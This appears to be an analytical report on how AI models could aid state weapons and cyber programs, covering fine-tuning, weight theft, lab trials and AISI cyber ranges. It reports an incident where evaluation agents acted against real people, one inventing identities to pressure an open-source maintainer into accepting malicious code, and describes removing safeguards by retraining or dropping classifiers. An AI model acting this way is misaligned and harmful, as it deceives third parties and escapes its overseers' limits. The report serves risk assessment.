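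The value of training data seems to depend on how closely it relates to the subject of interest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test with Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on related viruses, using one graphics processor (GPU), the model predicted the sequences of a species left out of the fine-tuning about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that less knowledge carried over between more distant groups. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, and knowledge of the others did not make up for the loss. If secret records behave similarly, they would help a state most with close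 relatives of things it has already studied.

Models of ordinary text seem to withstand more fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models trained on filtered data against more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, and found them unusually resistant. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing the safeguard in that study would still cost under $100 if the attacker had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it.

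None of these experiments measured harm. Predicting a protein sequence well is far from making a weapon, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, so small differences between model sizes could be due to chance. But the protein models had failed because they lacked information, which the missing data supplied, whereas gpt-oss had failed in cybersecurity because it lacked persistence and skill with tools, which a few hundred puzzles did not supply. Secret data should therefore be most useful to a state where its model is already competent but lacks facts.

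### The phage genomes

The bacteriophage project described earlier shows how much work can surround fine-tuning. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) was the work of eight researchers, most of them at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute. They started with Evo 1 and Evo 2, which had already been trained on more than two million phage genomes, and fine-tuned both on about 15,000 genomes from the family of one small, well-studied phage. Neither model could reproduce that phage's genome from its opening letters before the fine-tuning, but both could afterwards.

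The team then had to write its own program to identify the phage's genes. The genes overlap, and standard programs could identify at most seven of the eleven, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes*. The researchers used their program, with other filters, to choose 302 designs from thousands. They built 285 of these, which yielded the 16 working phages.

Designs close to natural genomes did best. King and colleagues counted each design's protein-altering mutations relative to the nearest natural phage. Three of the five designs with up to 25 such mutations worked, as did 11 of 42 with 25 to 50 and 2 of 14 with 50 to 75. None of the other 224 worked. Seven of the 16 working phages also picked up further mutations during synthesis or growth, some of which were essential. Those essential mutations corrected mistakes by the model that nobody could have identified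 from the computer output.

This took a university-sized team, far smaller than a state program. The team had expertise, a good laboratory, public data on the right family of phages, and time to build tools when the standard ones failed. An evaluator who had only questioned the original models about this phage would have recorded a failure. The difference between that result and the team's is an elicitation gap, produced in a harmless case with fairly modest resources.

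The same approach might not work for a dangerous virus. The phage has a tiny genome, which was the first DNA genome anyone sequenced in full, and biologists have studied the phage for decades. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. A secret program would not publish such a study, so the absence of one is better evidence about open science than about states.

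### When extra data made models worse

More data does not always help, even when it looks relevant. The clearest example is a task in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. It involved adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, chose 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, or capsid, and the model had to predict which would assemble properly.

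Each model had up to 24 hours, one GPU and no internet access, and made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one condition it could only reason about the problem. In another it also had ESM-2 ready to use. In the other three it had a collection of proteins on which it could train its own small predictor. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working capsid above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

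| What the model had | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| ESM-2, ready to use | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| A general protein database | 0.748 | 0.834 |
| Public data on this kind of virus | 0.783 | 0.827 |
| Both datasets | 0.746 | 0.833 |

Neither model did better with any of the datasets than with reasoning alone, though the differences for Mythos Preview are small enough to be noise. Based on all the models it tested, Anthropic blames the specialist data and says several did well with the general database. The scores for Opus 4.8 only partly fit that explanation, because the general database lowered them more than the specialist data did.

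The specialist data had a hidden flaw because it came from a different serotype, a variety of the virus with a different capsid, and its patterns did not necessarily hold for the test. The models trained on it without being told to, and Anthropic interprets the result as a sign of weak judgment in open-ended scientific work.

A state could make the same mistake. Records from an old design or a different strain might mislead a model about a new one, and secrecy may keep the people who know how the records were produced from talking to the people training the model. But a state's scientists could recognise the mismatch, check the predictions against new measurements and discard the misleading records, whereas the models in the test could submit their predictions only once and without outside help.

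The task is also weak evidence about secret data because nobody fine-tuned Opus 4.8. Opus trained a separate, much smaller predictor instead, so the test measured its judgment about data more than the value of having data. That judgment seems to be improving. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the new model had the highest median score in all five conditions and that its performance stayed steady when it had the misleading data.

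Another task in the same document gives a better idea of how much good records might help. Models had to design RNA sequences that would score highly on an undisclosed laboratory measurement. Mythos 5 and two other Claude models produced better designs when they could read eight earlier attempts with their scores. They also had 24 hours instead of two and twice the text allowance, so the extra time may have helped as much as the records. A state with files on its own past experiments could give a model similar records without any fine-tuning.

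### How a state could get the weights

The easiest way to get a model's weights is to download ones that a developer has published. After publication, the developer can't recall them, watch what users do with them or stop anyone from retraining them. However, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, put the lag at six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the figure. Zhang thinks the gap has narrowed considerably, and Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that frontier abilities reach open models within "a few months". Six months to a year is still the best explicit estimate, but the true lag may now be close to six months or shorter.

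These are estimates of general ability. The lag could be longer in weapons-related biology, where some developers filter the training data, although a state with the missing data might undo the filtering with little effort. A lag of this length matters little to a program that expects to run for ten years. If an evaluator finds that a closed model is dangerous and its developer restricts it, a patient state may only need to wait for an open model of similar ability.

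A state that will not wait could try to steal a closed model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a very capable, well-funded state that tried hard enough "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology capabilities without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it is more credible because companies seldom volunteer that their defences might fail. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 only narrowly below its threshold for help with novel weapons.

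Theft would remove most of the model's protection at once. Anthropic sells public access to the same weights under the name Claude Fable 5, with separate programs called classifiers that detect risky requests and block them or pass them to a weaker model. A thief who ran the weights on other computers would leave the classifiers out. Any refusals built into the weights would remain, but the gpt-oss study suggests that a competent team could train those away.

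Anyone who stole a model's weights would still need skill to use the model well. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes considerable knowledge of both the science and the model, and often several rounds of trial and error. A state program is more likely than most thieves to have people who can do this. It would also need enough computing power to run a very large model, which is a real obstacle for poorer states.

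Building a model domestically is the most expensive route, and only a few states have companies that can build one near the frontier. China is one of them, as the DeepSeek models show. A government that controlled the whole process could include its secret data from the beginning and would not depend on a foreign developer's choices. But the benefit of including that data from the beginning may not justify the cost of building from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing viral proteins to their largest filtered model, then gave the same further training to that model and to one trained on those proteins from the start. The two scored within 0.001 of each other on new viral tests. If that holds for much larger language models, a state could get nearly the full benefit of its secret data by fine-tuning a model that someone else paid to build.

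## Laboratories, intelligence support and defended targets

States also have resources that training cannot give a model. Their weapons programs have laboratories, materials, test sites and factories. Their cyber programs have spies, analysts and access to networks that their staff broke into years ago. Most tests leave all of this out, but one large trial gave its participants a laboratory, and in a recent cyber test an error gave the models a head start much like one a state might have.

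### What facilities do for a weapons program

Obtaining materials is often the first obstacle. A private group that knows what it needs still has to find a seller, pay, and avoid attracting attention. A government can buy through its own companies and universities, license its staff to handle dangerous substances, and sometimes make the material itself. Once a government has the material, the remaining problems are calculation, engineering and troubleshooting, where a model could help more.

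A laboratory lets staff find out which of a model's suggestions are wrong, as the phage researchers did, then describe the failure to the model and ask again. Test sites serve the same purpose for a finished weapon, which may fail even if each part works on its own.

Several historical biological weapons programs struggled with production. A state with engineers and a plant can work through production failures, perhaps with a model's help. Participants in a short test never reach production, so they never ask the model about these problems.

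Evaluators have done very little testing that involves laboratories, intelligence support or defended targets. Amazon's study of 527 people stopped at written plans. Hands-on laboratory studies of language models are rare, and most have been short or had ten or fewer participants.

### The 153-participant laboratory trial

The main exception is the trial that Chan and colleagues cite, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81 percent were undergraduates.

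The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Every participant had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

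The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was adeno-associated virus, the harmless kind also used in the capsid task. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

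Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. None of the separate tasks showed a significant difference either, although model users did better on four of the five. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. Model users also finished that task about six days sooner.

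The result is much less precise than the number of participants would normally allow, because so few of them finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller, useful one.

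The models helped least with DNA assembly, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next.

These participants don't closely resemble any real threat actor. They had a fully equipped laboratory, free supplies and DNA sequencing results within a day, which few lone attackers would have. But they had no teacher or colleagues, and the rules barred them from studying at home. Each had at most 156 hours, almost exactly the labour in RAND's second tier, the individual professional. Participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up the laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises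 instead of one continuous project.

The trial mainly shows that a good laboratory was not enough to make a 2025 chatbot very useful to unskilled people. A state weapons program would put trained staff in that laboratory. They might gain more from the same advice because they could use it properly, or less because they already knew it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from the models in the cell task, but 84 percent of participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale. The models are also well over a year old now. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

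### The UK institute's cyber ranges

Evaluators can come closer to reproducing a complete operation in cybersecurity, because all of it can take place on computers they own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for attack exercises, called cyber ranges, then gives a model a goal and lets it work alone.

The Last Ones, an AISI test, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and also got through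 Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

These tests were fairly lenient. The attacks began with network access, and the builders of The Last Ones had deliberately left a route to the goal. The tests had no active defenders, and AISI notes that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI spent five months designing its next major range, Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. This time, the designers did not plant an attack route. Each model began without login credentials and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

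In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs below come from the technical report, as summarised in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
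| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Besides applying known methods, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

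A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra would fit within the time and money of RAND's lowest tier, the hobbyist. A fourth-tier budget of $10 million would pay for nearly 60,000 such runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never succeeded. AISI thinks it might have done so with more time, a larger allowance of text or different prompting, so its failures do not show that it lacked the ability.

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack for several reasons. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One set of Windows protections was turned off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

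OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off too, so the result applies to someone who has evaded them or has an unrestricted copy of a similar model. Such copies may become available fairly soon. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that open models might not keep up with the latest jumps in capability.

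### What an intelligence service would add

In a real operation, attackers have to choose a target, learn how its network works, get in, find the right machines without being noticed, and make sense of what is there. Intelligence services can help with all of this. The table compares some of their resources with what the models had in Zero Energy.

| Resource | Step it removes or eases | In Zero Energy |
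|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Mapping the network and identifying its software | The models had to explore for themselves |
| Insiders | Getting passwords, or reaching a network with no outside connection | None |
| Access gained years before | Breaking in | Something similar, through the router error |
| Supply chains | Getting past outer defences by tampering with products the target trusts | None |
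| Intelligence analysts | Choosing a target and interpreting what attackers find | AISI chose the goal |

Knowledge of the target may be especially valuable when combined with AI agents, because it would let a state practise. If its spies learned which equipment and software a network used, the state could build a copy and have agents attack it repeatedly. Nobody at the target would see these attacks, so the state could make the hundreds of attempts that Wallace and colleagues thought would deter an intruder who wanted to stay hidden. At Zero Energy's median price, a thousand practice runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000. The copy would have to be accurate, and building it could take months, as building Zero Energy did.

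Insiders and access gained earlier spare attackers the break-in, which is risky because strange traffic or a failed login can alert the defenders. An insider can also warn them about a planned change to the network. A model might find its own way in, as the two OpenAI models did, but an attacker who already has a working password doesn't need to take that risk.

The analysts' work is harder to compare because the ranges barely include it. A model in Zero Energy had a specific password to find. A state that wants to know how far a rival's research has progressed must first work out who would know and where they keep their files, and then judge whether the stolen documents are important, outdated or fake. Language models can read far more documents than a team of analysts can, so this may be one of the tasks where they help a state most, but a range that ends when the model gets a password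 doesn't test it.

### Weighing the Zero Energy result

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance. A state could supply any of these, so Zero Energy may understate what the same models would do for a state. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is how a state would probably use them.

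The models succeeded with almost none of a state's resources, which suggests that those resources may no longer matter very much. This is largely true for Zero Energy itself. When a model already succeeds every time, insiders and analysts could only help it succeed faster or more cheaply. People who never had a hacking team probably gain the most from such a model, while a state that could already break into similar networks gains mainly speed and volume.

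The test does not support that conclusion for well-defended targets. An insider, or access that nobody has noticed for years, is valuable largely because it keeps attackers hidden from people who are looking for them. Nobody was looking in Zero Energy, so the test could not measure the value of staying hidden. The result is therefore a floor only for networks like this one, and the models might do considerably worse against an alert security team.

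Other tests suggest that some targets are still out of reach for a model working alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware by GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy. The model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite". Inside knowledge could make the most difference on targets as difficult as the Elite ones, because the model still needs help with them.

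The success at Zero Energy still matters for judging risk from states because it shows that the ability exists. One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" rating is by being able to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI says its results support it. The definition does not depend on who is using the model, so evaluators did not have to imitate a state to find that the model met it.

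### Legal and safety limits on realism

Evaluators could make their tests more realistic, but the law prevents them from doing much of what a state can do. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to break into a computer without permission. Owners can give permission, and many companies pay specialists to attack their systems, but no foreign defence ministry is likely to agree to this. A state's hackers may break the target country's laws, but their own government has no wish to prosecute them.

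Weapons tests face even tighter limits. The Biological Weapons Convention bans making biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans making chemical weapons. Both allow protective research, so some government laboratories can lawfully work with dangerous agents, but neither allows an evaluator to build a weapon to see whether a model helped. Even lawful work could cause an accident, which is a good reason to use a harmless virus, as Hong and colleagues did.

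Cyber tests seemed safer until 28 July 2026, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had been giving agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

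In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. Some of the instructions also contained an error that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

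This incident was a more realistic test of a supply-chain attack than AISI could have run on purpose, because it involved real software and a real person who was free to be suspicious. The attack failed, but this is only one case, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances. A state could also spend years building a believable identity, whereas all of the agents' unauthorised activity took place within four days.

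Other evaluators besides AISI had this problem. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an AI security company, had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and that a model broke into a real website, which it apparently treated as part of the exercise. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

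AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. These precautions are sensible, but every real attacker has internet access. The models in Zero Energy had none, so they could not look up documentation or download another tool, as even a hobbyist can.

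## What uplift means for a state that already has a program

A state's staff, data and laboratories help it get more out of a model, but they also let it do more without one. Someone who could never build a weapon alone gains from a model only if it enables them to build a weapon. A state that already makes weapons or breaks into foreign networks can gain in other ways, which many tests do not measure.

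### Six forms of uplift

CSIS recommends measuring how a model changes the speed, scale, reliability and concealment of a harmful project, and the expertise the project requires. For a state program, it helps to separate six possible gains.

| Form of uplift | Example | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Success instead of failure | A project that would have failed works | Completion rates with and without the model |
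| Earlier success | A project takes three years instead of five | Time to completion |
| Lower cost | The same result takes half the staff | Labour and money spent per result |
| A new kind of weapon | The state builds something nobody has built before | Results that specialists could not have reached alone |
| Larger scale | The state attacks 1,000 networks instead of ten | Total output when many copies of the model work at once |
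| Better concealment | Inspectors or defenders notice later, or never | How often a watchful opponent detects the work |

A test that measures only one of success, time, cost and concealment can miss gains in the others. If a trial records only whether people finish a task, and everyone in both groups finishes, it will show no uplift even if the model halved the time. In the 153-person laboratory trial, completion rates did not differ significantly, but people with models finished the cell task about six days sooner. Saving six days matters little to a beginner who never finishes the whole project, but a state program that saved a tenth of its time at every step would finish a ten-year project a year early. Zero Energy recorded success, time and cost, but not concealment.

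Real attacks show the same problem. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed, but the attackers used no new kinds of weakness, and NCSC said their tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability". An evaluator who tested those tools only for new abilities would have missed these changes.

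NCSC was describing typical attackers, not the best state teams, but it expects AI to affect hostile actors in general in much the same way. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of NCSC's annual review, says AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

How much a gain matters depends partly on what opponents would have done in the time it saves. If a state finishes a weapon two years early, the effect may be small if nobody would have used those years to stop it, but it is serious if inspectors would have found the plant in that time.

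### Relative and absolute uplift

Evaluators can express a gain as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can reverse their conclusion about who gains more.

| | Chance of success without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 percentage points |
| State | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 10 percentage points |

The model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, but raises the state's chance of success by only about a sixth. Yet it adds one success for every ten attempts by states, compared with one for every 1,100 or so attempts by novices.

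The danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. With these numbers, 111 novices would together gain as many expected successes as one state would. The state's weapon would probably be far more destructive, although the state might never use it.

Ratios that compare chances of success also have a ceiling. Vaccaro and colleagues, who prefer the ratio, advise researchers to plan a trial around the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase. That threshold may be sensible for novices, but an actor whose chance of success is already above 20 percent cannot become five times as likely to succeed. For the state in the example, the highest possible ratio is 1.67. Ratios of speed or output have no such limit and may suit states better.

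The state's ten points would also be hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5 percent significance level. By a standard formula, each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. A fivefold rise from 10 to 50 percent requires 28 participants per group. A rise from 60 to 70 percent requires 585 per group, or 1,170 in all, more than seven times as many as took part in the laboratory trial. An evaluator with enough money could perhaps recruit 1,170 people for one task, but there are not 1,170 state programs to recruit.

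### The argument that states gain little

A state that already has a capable program has less room to improve. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that sophisticated actors might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to invest heavily in getting good work out of a model, as long as the model is not much better than people. A weapons laboratory already has experienced staff and decades of records, so its staff would already know much of what a model could explain to a novice.

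Chan and colleagues agree that states may gain less in relative terms, but argue that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, proprietary data, automated laboratories and advanced infrastructure. One reason is that a large organisation can apply the same small gain across many staff. If a model saved everyone in a 1,000-person program a tenth of their working time, it would free the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, whereas one person working alone full-time would save about four hours a week.

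Specialists may also have more to learn from models than the argument assumes. Chan and colleagues cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The leading model answered 43.8 percent correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas. Chan and colleagues caution that such a score does not show that a model can complete a project, but it does suggest that models can give experts information they lack.

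The reply shows that a small gain could be important to a state, but it doesn't show that any state has made one. Chan and colleagues cite no trial with a government weapons laboratory. But Barnett and Thiergart themselves expect states to invest more in models that exceed human abilities, save a lot of money or automate attacks at scale. The HAWK attack and Zero Energy suggest that models have reached that point in some computational work. The argument that states gain little remains much stronger for physical weapons.

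### Leading programs and weaker ones

The argument also treats all states as equally capable. A leading program has experts in every part of the work, while a weaker one may have good engineers and a decent laboratory but lack a few specialists it cannot train or hire. Another set of invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a project has four stages, all of which must succeed, and success at one stage does not affect the chance of success at the others.

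| Program | Chance of success without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading: 90% at each stage; the model raises each to 95% | 66% | 81% |
| Weaker: 90% at three stages and 10% at one; the model raises the weak stage to 50% | 7% | 36% |
| Weaker: 90% at three stages and 10% at one; the model cannot help with the weak stage but raises the others to 95% | 7% | 9% |

A weaker program gains more than the leading program, in both relative and absolute terms, if it lacks only expertise that a model can provide, but it gains almost nothing if it lacks material or a factory. The states with the most to gain may therefore be those with mid-level programs that mainly lack knowledge.

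History suggests that outside knowledge can be hard to use. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Montgomery examines the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole European plans for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and omitted the reasons the designers chose certain materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to develop its eventual design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves.

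Khan later helped Libya and Iran, which inherited the same difficulties. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Montgomery concludes that countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. North Korea, which chose a better design and moved quickly to make the parts itself, had more success.

Unlike someone with a stolen blueprint, a model's user can ask why a design has a certain feature, or what to do when the recommended material is unavailable. That might remove part of the problem Pakistan had. But a model's advice could also lead an inexperienced team to attempt something too ambitious, and the team might not find out for years. Uplift can be negative, and a program without good specialists is probably most at risk.

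### Nuclear weapons

A model may supply knowledge for nuclear weapons work, but not material. Allison and Herzog argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that language models could lower the barrier of tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced staff through technical work. No company needs to train a model for this purpose, because companies already have commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability carries over to weapons. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, leading models could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

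But even an excellent designer has to wait for a plant to produce enough uranium or plutonium. Allison and Herzog accept that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops". A state that has the knowledge but no material is like the weaker program that gained two points.

The main concern is that AI, together with simulation and 3D printing, might make more of a program small enough to hide. Inspectors concentrate on the production of weapons material because it usually requires large facilities or releases detectable emissions. The final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories and are much harder to detect.

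Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of this contest. They define a Relative Advantage Index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability of a state to hide a program and D is the ability of others to find it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins well ahead. P follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which stands for the limits of material and physics, while D rises in occasional steps. As the index rises, a secret program becomes less likely to be found, but the chance of discovery never falls below 10 percent.

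They assume that states start one secret program every 20 years on average. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

| How fast the technology that helps states hide improves | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 0.26 | 23% |
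| Doubles every seven months | 0.40 | 33% |
| Doubles every seven months, and more states try as hiding gets easier | 1.44 | 76% |

Allison and Herzog chose these inputs because they seemed plausible, and they present the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. By far the largest increase comes from the assumption that easier concealment would tempt up to four times as many states to try. Without it, the expected number of undetected attempts could not exceed 0.45, however good the technology became. Evaluators cannot check that assumption by testing an AI model, because it concerns what political leaders would decide.

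Montgomery doubts that emerging technologies will change the balance much. A building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean enrichment site. Governments have also responded to past surprises by tightening export controls. Allison and Herzog reply that AI spreads more easily than centrifuges did, since many countries already have people who know how to use it. Their reply is persuasive for design and calculation, but it doesn't address the heat that centrifuges give off.

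States that already have nuclear weapons also have fissile material, so the main physical limit matters less to them. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help such states develop a new kind of warhead, one that produces a fusion explosion without the fission explosion that today's thermonuclear weapons need to start it. They offer no evidence that any model is close to helping with this. Testing whether a model could help would also be very hard, because the people best able to judge its proposals work inside the weapons programs.

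### Biology and cyber operations

Biology has no equivalent of fissile material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and require only common laboratory equipment, so skill is one of the main barriers for novices. A model that could teach these skills would therefore remove more of the difficulty in biology than in nuclear work.

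State programs had some of that skill and still struggled, often with production and management. A model would help them most if it could diagnose failures at larger scales or combine what separate teams had learned. Tests designed for lone attackers do not measure that kind of help. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, proposes capability thresholds for individuals and very small groups, and says that misuse by states requires separate analysis. A model that stays below those thresholds could still be useful to a government laboratory.

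Cyber attackers don't have to wait for materials or laboratory work, so the most important gain may be larger scale. A state with 100 skilled hackers has to choose its targets carefully. If each hacker could supervise 50 capable AI agents, the state could attack many targets that were not worth the effort before.

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast uplift over the next two years for different types of actor. For phishing and similar deception, NCSC expected "significant uplift" for novices, though "from low base", and somewhat less for the most capable states. It still judged those states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, so novices could improve more than states and remain far behind them.

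NCSC expected AI to give states minimal help, and novices none, in moving through a network after breaking in. That part of its forecast no longer held by December 2026, when two OpenAI models could move through all of Zero Energy without help.

### The unknown baseline

These comparisons all require a figure for what the state could do without the model, and outsiders do not have one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state's maximum capability is classified and public information supports only limited inferences. NCSC draws on classified intelligence, but in 2024 it said only that there was a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough malware to train a model to evade security filters. NCSC may have known more, but an evaluator at a private company would have had only the published statement.

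Outside estimates of state weapons programs have been both too low and too high. Nuclear inspectors largely missed Iraq's program before 1991. Iraq later ordered aluminium tubes that American officials took for centrifuge parts, but Montgomery notes that the tubes were for rocket motors.

Uplift is the difference between a state's chance of success with a model and its chance without it, and an evaluator knows neither number. Even if the evaluator knew that the chance with the model was 70 percent, the uplift would be 30 percentage points if the chance without it was 40 percent, but only two if it was 68 percent.

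Looking for results that no expert has published doesn't avoid the problem, because a state program may already have found them in secret. A signals intelligence agency, for example, could have found the weakness in HAWK before Claude Mythos Preview did, and it would have had good reason not to disclose it. It is more practical to report uplift for several assumed baselines, much as Chan and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for different groups of users. Government evaluators with access to intelligence on foreign programs may be able to rule out some of those baselines.

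The baseline also changes as defenders adopt AI. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than 1,000 in one month. Some of those flaws may have been in a state's secret stock, and the state might then need AI just to replace them. It would seem to have gained nothing since the year before, even though its uplift would be large compared with what it could now do without AI.

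### Whether states need testing at all

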